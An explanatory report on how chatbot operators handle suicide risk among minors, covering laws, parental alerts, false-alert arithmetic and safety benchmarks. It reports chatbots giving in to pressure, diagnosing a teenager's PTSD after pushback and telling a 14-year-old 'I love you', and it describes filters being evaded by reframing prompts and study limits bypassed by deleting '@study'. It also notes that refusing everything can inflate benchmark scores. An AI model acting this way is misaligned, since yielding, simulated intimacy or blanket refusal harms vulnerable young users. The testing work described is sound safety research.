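Operators need to plan in advance how a chatbot will respond when a message, such as a goodbye, may signal suicide risk, and which people will become involved. The APA's June 2025 panel asked for human oversight, which could mean oversight by any of four groups.

Clinicians can write the crisis protocol, the fixed steps that a chatbot and its operator take when a user may be in danger. Their work affects every later conversation, but they don't see those conversations. Trained reviewers read the conversations that a filter flags. Crisis line counsellors talk to the teenager directly, but only if she calls or texts. A parent can sit with her or take her to hospital, but may be asleep or may be the person she is afraid of. An operator that advertises "human oversight" should say which of these people it means, because hiring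 a psychologist to review a protocol once doesn't provide reviewers on duty at night.

### The November 2025 advisory on mental health

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), written with a panel of 15 experts, covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps that people use for mental health. It does not cover regulated treatments, such as apps approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

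The panel mainly advises against replacing a qualified professional with chatbots or wellness apps, though they may supplement one. Some studies have linked purpose-built wellness products to less stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety, but none of those studies included general-purpose chatbots. The panel calls these tools' ability to manage a crisis "limited and unpredictable". Most chatbots work mainly from the user's words, whereas a therapist can also notice a flat voice or a long silence and usually has a legal duty to report danger.

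The panel also recognises that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people, including those in unsafe homes. So although it advises people not to rely on chatbots in a crisis, it asks developers to prepare for one. Every app should have a crisis protocol, rigorously tested routes to human help, and immediate contact details for services such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Psychologists should take part throughout development, and human reviewers should regularly audit a representative sample of conversations.

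These recommendations are based on clinical experience and early research. No large trial has compared crisis protocols for chatbots, and the advisory lists what role AI should have in crisis care as a question for researchers.

### Rules against posing as a therapist

The advisory asks developers to stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, and asks legislators to outlaw the practice. A ban on false claims to hold a licence would stop a chatbot from calling itself a psychologist, but might miss one that calls itself a therapist, a term the advisory says is unregulated in most states.

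States address this gap differently. New York's law bars a chatbot from implying any professional relationship with a minor, which would cover "I'm your therapist" whether or not the chatbot mentions a licence. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against material misrepresentations to minors about a companion's identity or capabilities, including when the user asks directly. California's SB 1119 regulates what the chatbot does as well as what it calls itself. In the text published by GovBuddy, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a regulated medical device also covered by the federal health privacy law.

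Treatment is hard to distinguish from ordinary advice. If a 16-year-old asks whether she has depression, "You have moderate depression" is a diagnosis, while "Those can be signs of depression, and a doctor or school counsellor can find out" is information. A breathing exercise before an exam is probably ordinary advice, but a six-week course of exercises for panic attacks looks like treatment. A cautious operator might refuse all of these, leaving some teenagers without simple, low-risk coping advice.

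### A crisis protocol, step by step

Suppose a 15-year-old is in a role-play with a chatbot character. At 11:40 p.m. she writes, "I don't want to be here any more."

#### Detecting the danger and responding

The software first has to detect when a minor may be talking about themselves rather than a fictional story. Oregon requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts, suicidal intent and self-harm, but does not define them. Washington's law also requires protocols to identify eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

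A filter that checks only the latest message will miss some attempts to get around it. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, one tester played a 13-year-old who asked a dangerous question. When ChatGPT redirected her, she reframed the question as a school project and then as a question about cooking. A filter that checked either later version without the first might classify it as harmless. Filters also need to detect dangers other than suicide. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they missed warning signs of several conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

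If the software detects possible danger during role-play, the chatbot should drop its character so the minor knows the story has stopped. It could write, "This is the AI, outside the story. Do you mean you're thinking about killing yourself?" Suicide-prevention training teaches people to ask directly, and research has not found that asking gives someone the idea.

#### Referring her and stepping up the response

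If she says yes, the chatbot should give her a way to reach a person. In the United States, it should provide links that let her call or text 988 in one tap. For users under 25, Oregon also allows a referral to an accredited youth line. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* describes one such service, YouthLine, where trained teenagers answer calls and messages from peers, who might talk to them even if they won't talk to an adult.

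Many protocols could end once the chatbot gives a crisis number, but the user may ignore it and keep writing. Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides additional intervention when a user continues to express suicidal or self-harm thoughts after a referral. Showing the same referral card five times would be hard to defend under that standard. A better protocol might have the chatbot ask whether the user is alone and who could be with them, offer to start the call, and move the conversation to the top of a reviewer's queue.

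Oregon's standard leaves the details to clinicians, which makes sense because good practice may change faster than the law. But the standard applies to the protocol's design and does not require a clinician to be on duty. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Oregon SB 1546 AI Companion Law 2026*, so there is no record yet of how operators interpret it.

#### Deciding whom to tell

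From July 2027, California will require an operator to take further action when it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. The operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so, give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent helpline, or do both.

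Operators may use the parental notice only if it does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child. For example, one of the institute's test characters, "Amara", is a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and says he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. An operator that had read her messages should choose the helpline. If she had never mentioned the abuse, the operator could not know that an alert might endanger her. Telling her about the notice before sending it would give her a chance to object, though California does not specify which must come first.

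The helpline option has a different weakness, which is that California requires the operator to provide the connection but the child does not have to use it. If the girl in the role-play sees a "Call 988" button and closes the app, the operator may have complied even though no person knows she is in danger. Yet the helpline is the only one of the two options available for a child with no linked parent. An operator that wants to do more could have a reviewer check whether the girl connects and, if she does not, decide whether to contact the emergency services, though this may be impossible if the operator does not know where she is.

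A separate section of the law requires an operator to notify a parent "if practicable" when it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. That section has no express exception for dangerous parents. A legislature could fix this by repeating the exception there.

#### Following up

People who work with suicidal patients usually check on them after the first crisis. The day after a minor discloses suicidal thoughts, a chatbot could ask whether she reached anyone, if the law lets it use the disclosure. The operator should also review what happened, including how long it took to detect the crisis and whether she used the referral.

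Oregon will require operators to publish the number of crisis referrals they make each year. The count will show that a protocol is in use, but it will be hard to interpret. A high count may mean that many users are in distress or that the filter flags harmless text such as song lyrics, while a low count may mean that the operator is missing nearly all the users in distress.

### When parents and experts would send an alert

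Parents and professionals disagree about how serious a conversation should be before a parent hears about it. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people in the United States. Five took part in a pilot, and the main study included eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology.

The researchers based the interviews on eight excerpts from 253 chat logs donated by eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. Each participant in the main study read four excerpts and discussed the benefits, the risks and what the system should have done.

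Parents often called a conversation high risk after a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious exchange, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. The experts generally wanted to reserve parental alerts for crises and handle ordinary sadness or loneliness with support and resources inside the app. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one parent wanted an alert "even if it's the most minor conversation".

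The experts and the parents both had good reasons. The experts worried that teenagers who feel watched stop confiding, and that some parents overreact or don't know how to help. Parents are responsible for their child's safety, usually have no clinical training and can act at home immediately. Yu and colleagues describe parents who wanted to give their children room to grow but found it difficult once they imagined the worst outcome.

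The experts also disagreed about what counts as a crisis. One said that an app should report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Another said that it should respond to a passing mention with a hotline and tell parents only if a pattern developed. An operator that adopts "crisis-only" alerts therefore has to decide which of these thresholds to use.

Participants agreed more about what an alert should contain. Both groups preferred context and advice to raw transcripts. Participants suggested including a short summary, a risk level, how often the problem had occurred and help with starting the conversation. For example, an alert might report that a child had mentioned self-harm three times since Monday, indicate how urgent this was and include an opening question. The parent could then act without seeing what the child had said about a friend.

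The sample was small and self-selected, and four of the 13 experts completed only part of the study. To qualify, experts needed a relevant degree or work experience, so some may never have treated a suicidal teenager. The researchers counted anyone who was both a parent and an expert as an expert. No teenagers took part in the interviews, although the experts' main argument is about how teenagers would react to being watched. The study explains the disagreement well, but it can't show which threshold would protect more young people.

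### Parental controls and alerts in current products

ChatGPT has offered parental alerts since September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation that links their accounts, according to Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*. Parents can then block ChatGPT during set hours and turn off voice mode and image generation, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. When the controls launched, The Decoder reported that a warning system would detect possible self-harm and alert parents or, if necessary, the emergency services. OpenAI said at the time that a small, specially trained team would review these cases before contacting parents.

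OpenAI has since extended its parental alerts to other dangers. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of its page on parental controls, says these alerts are not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August the company added alerts about eating disorders.

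In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that showed parents how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they had said. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. Such summaries may help a parent notice a habit, but a weekly email is too slow to alert them when a child is in immediate danger.

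There appears to be no public figure for how many families have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey in which almost half of parents did not use the parental controls available to them across digital media. That suggests much wider use than Snapchat's 2%, but the survey can count parents as users even if they have only set a limit on a games console.

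#### The test of ChatGPT's alerts

For its October 2026 assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts, each with a teenage age and linked to a parent's account. Testers played four characters who were suicidal, were self-harming or had an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

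The institute received four alerts during separate tests that lasted weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and another arrived three days after. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic, but neither gave the time of the conversation or was repeated as the conversations continued.

OpenAI disputes the test. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help page. A spokesperson said most of the tests may have ended before the controls were active, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters report. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no timely alert.

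That objection weakens the test, because the institute did not say how many accounts had been linked long enough. If only three or four had, the missing alerts would be weak evidence of how often the system fails. But the delay is itself a fault if parents don't know about it. A mother who links the accounts at nine in the evening because she fears for her son would reasonably expect the alerts to work by ten.

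The institute reports that some AI mental health apps made for teenagers did better, phoning a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of the first explicit disclosure. This shows that a fast alert is technically possible, but ChatGPT may be unable to match that speed easily because those apps expect such conversations and serve far fewer people. Alerts are only a backup to the chatbot's own reply, and ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's psychiatrists considered warranted.

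OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on the day the assessment appeared. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The Chinese account adds that in nearly half of the teenage conversations that included a break reminder, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have stopped anyway. Low average use is also weak evidence about alerts, because a teenager can disclose a crisis in one minute.

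### Why most alerts would be false

As with age prediction, the rarer the group a detector is meant to identify, the larger the share of its alerts that are false. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 teenage users, and 1,500 of them are at acute risk of suicide in a given month. The detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are hypothetical.

The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 teenagers at risk and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985. So only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12%, are correct. A developer could easily overlook this problem if it tested the detector on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations, because about 99% of the alerts in that test would be correct.

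The next table compares the detector alone with two ways of checking its alerts. In the second row, human reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. In the third row, the system waits for two separate flags, and the detector's errors are independent.

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true | At-risk teenagers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
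| Detector, then human review | 1,215 | About 500 | 71% | 285 |
| Two separate flags | 1,215 | About 100 | 92% | 285 |

If the operator notified parents automatically, nearly nine out of ten alerts would be false. Some of the teenagers flagged by mistake would be unhappy and might benefit from a parent's attention, while others would have been writing a short story or studying *Romeo and Juliet*. Parents who received several false alerts might start to ignore them, and a teenager whose parents learned of her private worries by mistake might move to an app with no safeguards.

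Human review removes about 95% of the false alerts but misses another 135 teenagers at risk. At ten minutes a case, it would take about 1,900 hours a month, or the work of 12 full-time reviewers. The operator would need more reviewers to cover nights and busy evenings. A company with a million teenage users could afford this, but a small operator might have to share a review service with others.

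Waiting for two flags is similar to the experts' preference for patterns, but it would work less well than the table suggests because the detector's errors are rarely independent. For example, a student writing a play about suicide would trigger the detector in every scene. The delay could also be fatal for someone who sends only one clear message.

The more harm a mistaken response could do, the more checking it should get. Showing a helpline number to a student who doesn't need it does little harm, so the chatbot can do that for all 11,335 alerts without waiting for a reviewer. A message to a parent can do more harm, so a person should normally check it first. If a user says she intends to kill herself tonight, the operator should review her case first and might reasonably notify a parent before finishing the review, unless something in the conversation suggests that the parent is dangerous.

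Few of these alerts may reach a parent. If 2% of the teenagers have linked accounts, as on Snapchat, the operator could notify a parent in about 24 of the 1,215 confirmed cases, compared with about 608 if half do. The operator therefore can't treat parental alerts as its main crisis response, and the helpline referral has to work well without them.

Reviewing flagged conversations also can't identify the 150 teenagers whom the detector missed. The random audits that the American Psychological Association recommends could in theory find them, but the audits would need to be very large, because a sample of 2,000 unflagged users would contain, on average, 0.3 missed cases. Random audits are better at finding common problems, such as cold replies to lonely students. The operator would need to test its detector on simulated crises to measure how often it fails.

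### New York's limit on questions about emotions

New York's law could make it harder for a chatbot to find out whether a minor is in danger, because it bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions. The only exception in the New York State Senate's text is for "a direct response to a user prompt". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that the bill would impose some of the strictest restrictions in the country on chatbots that discuss mental health with children.

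The ban can stop a companion chatbot from getting a lonely child to confide in it, but clinical screening depends on asking questions that the patient has not invited. The US National Institute of Mental Health's suicide screening tool for young patients has four yes-or-no questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and staff may ask them even of a child who came in with a broken wrist. If the child answers yes to any of them, staff ask a fifth question about whether the child is having suicidal thoughts right now.

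If a user writes "I want to kill myself", asking whether she is in danger now is probably a direct response. The case is less clear if she writes, "I gave my cat to my cousin today. Can you help me with chemistry?" Giving away a pet can be a warning sign, but she may also have moved to a flat that doesn't allow animals. Asking her about suicide might go beyond a direct response to a request for chemistry help. A message the next morning asking how she feels would be even harder to defend, because she has not written anything that day and the law's memory clause also restricts using what she said before.

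The text has no express exception for a crisis, but an operator could argue that a question such as "Are you safe right now?" concerns danger more than emotion. The law also leaves in place New York's earlier statute on AI companions, which since November 2025 has required a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts. An operator covered by both laws could argue that it has to ask to address the risk. That argument may not help the operator of a homework chatbot, because the earlier statute covers a narrower group of products.

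California's text creates a similar but smaller conflict. A chatbot that asks a child screening questions and tells her she is at "moderate risk" could appear to be diagnosing her. It can avoid this by using her answers only to decide how quickly to connect her with a person.

New York's attorney general could issue a rule that a brief question about immediate safety counts as a direct response when a message contains a recognised warning sign. Allowing the chatbot to follow up the next day would probably require a change to the law. In the meantime, an operator can bring in a person sooner. The clause restricts what the chatbot generates, so a crisis counsellor who takes over the conversation can ask the girl how she feels and call her the next day.

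## Testing whether the safeguards work

An operator that has written a crisis protocol and banned simulated romance still has to check whether its chatbot follows those rules. Testers can grade the chatbot's replies, examine the whole product or study the people who use it.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Testers send one message and grade one reply | Anything that develops over a conversation |
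| Scripted conversations | Testers send every chatbot the same series of messages | How a teenager would react to each reply |
| Simulated teenagers | A second AI model plays the teenager and adapts its messages | Ways in which real teenagers write or behave differently |
| Adults on teenage accounts | People use the real app under a teenage birth date | Months of use; adults also have to guess how teenagers talk |
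| Clinicians' scoring | Clinicians grade the transcripts | Rare failures, because clinicians can read only a small sample |
| Field data | The operator studies real use after release | Problems its filters don't detect, and what happens after the chat |

### Single prompts

Developers can easily repeat single-prompt tests after every update. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven models with 500 such prompts. Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable replies to 2.3% of them and GPT-5.4 to 58.0%.

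These overall scores are a poor guide to how a model treats a young user, because eight of the 12 categories cover people who might use AI to harm a child. In the categories written from a child's point of view, Claude Fable 5 failed 26% of the prompts about using a chatbot as a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependence. GPT-5.5 failed 44% of the emotional dependence prompts.

A program can also score well on the test by refusing to help. One that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" would pass 99.9% of the time, even though some of the prompts come from children in crisis, who need more than a refusal. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues advise developers to measure excessive refusal separately.

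### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested current models in longer conversations. Twelve American clinicians described what a chatbot should and should not do in 72 initial scenarios. The researchers turned these descriptions into criteria and refined them over 11 rounds of clinician review, discussion and scoring. Of the final 22 criteria, 14 concern acute danger, six medical and therapeutic limits, and two romance and emotional dependence. One criterion requires the chatbot to check for suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm.

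The clinicians also wrote the 106 scenarios for the test itself, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for instance, the software copied the conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra, which played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, accepted the suggestion in one copy and declined it in the other, so the researchers could compare what the chatbot did next. In a small blind comparison, clinicians rated the simulated teenager's messages "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked them.

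The researchers tested 17 models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 18 chatbots. They tested each one with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the model to put safety first, avoid romance and discourage dependence. The tests produced 32,555 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded all the conversations. To check its grades, ten clinicians scored 30 of them before seeing the automated results, with three clinicians on each. At least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 judgements, and Claude matched 91% of those. That figure overstates how well Claude grades, because most of the judgements were that a criterion did not apply. For the 58 replies that both Claude and a clinician majority rated, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.55 across all the judgements.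 Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the chatbots under test, and 58 replies are too few to rule out a bias towards its own style.

The table shows failure rates for seven of the chatbots. The rates for individual models in the first two columns come from adding up the paper's counts.

| Model (November 2026) | No teenage prompt | With teenage prompt | Acute danger, with prompt | Medical limits, with prompt | Relationships, with prompt |
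|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 28.9% | 7.5% | 11.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.2% | 28.8% | 27.2% | 37.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 31.4% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 43.6% | 48.5% | 46.9% | 25.0% |
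| All 18 chatbots | 43.3% | 24.9% | 24.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% |

A chatbot counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so its failure rate in a single conversation would be lower.

The teenage prompt helped every chatbot, most of all with relationships. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romance and sex fell from 26% to 5%. Many of the improved replies were still only partly adequate, and the share that fully met the criterion for emotional dependence rose from about 4% to about 18%. The prompt did not help chatbots notice hints of suicide risk, and the failure rate there stayed at 52%. Failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%.

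An earlier benchmark from KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety, showed a similar pattern. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that every model improved when the testers told it the user was a child. Scores rose by 26 points on average, but by only 14 for psychological and emotional safety. Telling the model the user's age is therefore an easy first step for an operator, but it leaves much of the crisis problem unsolved.

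In Mock's test, chatbots' failures on mental health diagnosis also rose when the teenager pushed back against a refusal, by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 with it. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether she had post-traumatic stress disorder. It first told her that it couldn't diagnose her, but by its seventh reply, after she had complained that it was sending her away, it told her that she probably had the disorder or something very close to it.

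The reasoning that nine of the chatbots produced before replying helps explain such failures. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it did identify the risk, 58% still failed if it did not plan everything the criterion required, compared with 14% if it did. When chatbots deliberately skipped a step, it was nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. Developers may therefore gain more by training models to plan the next step than to spot danger, although the risks that models identify may also be easier to handle.

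Mock and colleagues accessed the models through developer interfaces, so their results don't reflect the filters, account settings and parental alerts in finished apps.

### Why safeguards weaken over a long conversation

Besides outweighing the operator's instructions, a long conversation contains every concession the model has already made, which probably makes the next one more likely.

In a conversation from SAFE-Teen, a 14-year-old who had talked to the chatbot every night for ten months asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say that it loved them. The model was running without a prompt for teenage users. A test that stopped after five exchanges would have recorded a pass, because the model refused twice and did not offer the words until its sixth reply, when it presented them as pretence. By the tenth reply it wrote only "I love you."

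Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, measured the decline in a study whose plan they had published in advance. They inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, up to 200 speaker turns into real and synthetic therapy transcripts, and asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

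Scores fell in every model family as conversations got longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy transcripts but only 38% in an adversarial one. Operators should therefore repeat the instructions, though this will help less with a user who keeps trying to make the model break them.

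A test can find failures sooner when the simulated user adapts to the chatbot. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 with 50 simulated adult patients. The chatbots first overstepped a limit after an average of 9.21 turns when the patient followed a fixed plan, and after 4.64 turns when the patient adapted to the chatbot's weaknesses. The most common breach was a guarantee such as "You will definitely be fine". The models are now old, but the result favours adaptive simulated users over scripted ones, because they exposed failures sooner and the breach rates were similar.

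A model that responds well to single prompts may not do as well over a whole conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on safety for Chinese adolescents. InternLM2.5-20B did best on single prompts, but GLM-4-32B did best over several turns. Even GLM-4-32B got negative scores in six of the ten conversations that involved relational pressure.

#### When every reply is safe

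A relationship with a chatbot can harm someone even if no single message breaks a rule. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint published in *JMIR Mental Health* in April 2026, points to compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. A kind reply such as "Sleep well, tell me about it tomorrow" contributes to the harm if a 15-year-old gets it at three in the morning for 60 nights in a row. A scorer who reads only one night's transcript can't see that pattern. The viewpoint calls for researchers to score whole conversations turn by turn, ask people how they feel and sleep afterwards, and let users donate their transcripts.

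Such follow-up can reveal changes that grading a chatbot's replies would miss. In *Beyond Her*, a June 2026 study of role-play companions, Deng, Xie and colleagues had 102 adults talk to characters for a week on a research platform that ran on GPT-4.1, then stop for a week. People who started out with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety felt better while they were chatting, but some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. Those without such problems stayed fairly stable. The cause is uncertain, because either the chats themselves or their sudden end could have made people worse.

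### Testing the finished product

A chatbot that does well when tested through a developer's interface can still fail in the app, so some testers open accounts and use the product as a teenager would. Brewster and colleagues' 2025 test of how chatbots respond to adolescent health crises is an early example, though operators have since replaced many of the models from that time.

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab have run a series of such tests together. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), they tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI with Llama 4 on 13 mental health conditions, using teenage accounts on every product except Claude, which didn't offer them. The chatbots often answered clear, brief prompts well but did much worse in longer conversations. In May 2026, the partners tested five therapy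 apps in more than 3,100 exchanges and found that such apps were often no safer than general chatbots, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026).

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains how its Youth AI Safety Institute rates products. Adult researchers play a range of teenage characters and often repeat a prompt, because a chatbot may answer it differently each time. The institute requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. A severe harm that occurs often enough determines the overall rating, so a product can pass most of its tests and still be rated "unacceptable". The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests but keeps control of what it publishes.

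This explains why the Youth AI Safety Institute could rate ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October 2026 even though GPT-6.1 Sol did better than most models in SAFE-Teen. With the teenage prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol still failed 12.7% of the ratings on acute danger, so it would miss a 95% pass mark. The institute also tested parts of the product that SAFE-Teen could not. For example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but a student could leave study hours set by a parent by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message.

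The same assessment shows why testers should not rely on one signal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), ChatGPT for Teens had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep users talking, but it still used other phrases that invited them to stay. A test that counted only questions would have missed those phrases and recorded a success.

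KORA has partly automated this kind of testing. For its report *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI playing a child held 1,144 conversations with 11 real apps, and an AI judge failed 47% of the conversations. Researchers also checked 22 features of each app, such as its sign-up process and privacy policy. The apps looked safer on those checks than in conversation.

Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had been disconnected since 2023. A scorer who read only the transcript might have given the referral full marks, so testers also need to call the numbers a chatbot gives out.

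KORA ran four conversations for each risk on each app. That is enough to find common problems but not to rule out rare ones. If an app passes all four, its true failure rate for that risk could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

### A release test for simulated romance

Suppose an operator wants to check that its chatbot never simulates romance with a teenager. The operator first defines failure as any reply in which the chatbot expresses or acts out romantic interest in the user, including inside a story. Advice about a crush is allowed, and so is an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

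The operator then writes 300 different scenarios with users aged 13 to 17. In 100 the user asks for romance directly, in 100 a role-play drifts towards it, and in 100 a lonely user slowly becomes more affectionate. A simulated teenager holds each conversation in the real app, using a teenage account. Each conversation lasts 30 exchanges, and the simulated teenager pushes back at least three times after a refusal. Two trained people read every transcript separately, a third settles disagreements, and the app passes only if there are no failures. At ten minutes a transcript, each of the two readers needs about 50 hours.

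If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A chatbot that passes therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of conversations gives roughly the same upper limit.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
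| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The test would reject a good chatbot, one that fails once in 1,000 conversations, about a quarter of the time. The operator could instead run about 475 trials and allow one failure, which would support the same conclusion.

Repeating the test until the chatbot passes would make a pass less meaningful. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 72% chance of passing at least one of five. After a failure, the operator should fix the cause and write new scenarios, because passing the old ones would show only that the chatbot had learned those cases.

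The 300 trials also have to differ from one another. If the operator ran 60 scenarios five times each and the chatbot always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the test would yield only 60 independent results, and the failure rate could be nearly 5%. The limit also rises, from 1% to about 1.1%, if the readers catch only 90% of failures.

A limit of 1% may still be too high for a large product. If teenagers try to start a romance in 100,000 conversations a month, the safeguards could fail in up to 1,000 of them. The result also applies only to conversations like those in the test and to the chatbot version the operator tested. Newer versions are not always safer. In Herlin's results, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

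Finally, the operator should run perhaps 100 harmless conversations, such as one in which a boy asks how to invite someone to a dance, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss love at all would pass the main test but be of little use to him.

### Testing with children and parents

None of these tests shows whether a family can use the controls, so the operator also has to watch parents and teenagers try them. It might ask a mother to link her account to her son's, turn off memory and explain when she would hear from the company if he told the chatbot he wanted to die. Her answer would show whether she knows about any delay before alerts start working, such as the one on ChatGPT.

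Small groups are enough to find common problems. If a confusing screen stops one family in five, a test with five families has a 67% chance of revealing it, and a test with 15 has a 96% chance. The operator should include parents who rarely use computers, families who speak another language at home and children with disabilities, since volunteers from its own staff would probably find the controls easy. It should also ask some teenagers to try to get round the limits, since they might well have found the "@study" trick in an afternoon.

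Research on harmful conversations is harder to do ethically. American rules for federally funded research generally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement, though an ethics board can waive the parent's permission in some cases. A waiver matters for a teenager who is afraid of a parent, because asking that parent for permission could reveal what she has been telling a chatbot. Researchers also need a clinician on call and must tell participants in advance when they would break confidentiality.

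These precautions often keep out the people a safeguard most needs to protect. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, along with people who had serious mental health conditions or were in psychiatric treatment. That was a sensible way to avoid harming participants, but it means their results may understate the risk to a depressed 15-year-old.

Researchers can reduce the danger without excluding minors. They can study past conversations that teenagers agree to donate, as Yu and colleagues did with Character.AI logs, or show teenagers a written exchange instead of having them take part in one, as Kim and colleagues did. They can also compare two versions of a product, as in the trial suggested for the homework company, as long as both versions include the full crisis response.

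### From better replies to better lives

No published trial appears to show that any chatbot safeguard makes minors less lonely, safer or healthier. Tests of chatbots measure what the program writes, on the assumption that better replies improve minors' lives. Common Sense Media states that its 2025 assessment did not measure the long-term effect on teenagers, whether they followed advice to seek help, or whether the helplines worked for them.

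The assumption is reasonable for some safeguards. Instructions for self-harm can hurt a child directly, so blocking them is worthwhile even without a trial. The assumption is weaker for limits on a chatbot's warmth or memory, which could lead some teenagers to return to their friends and others to switch to an app with no limits.

A large trial could settle some of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small change in loneliness (a tenth of a standard deviation), researchers would need about 1,600 teenagers in each group, and more if they assigned whole schools to groups instead of individual students. The homework company with 20,000 students could run a trial of that size. Detecting a change in suicide deaths would require a far larger trial because they are much rarer than loneliness.

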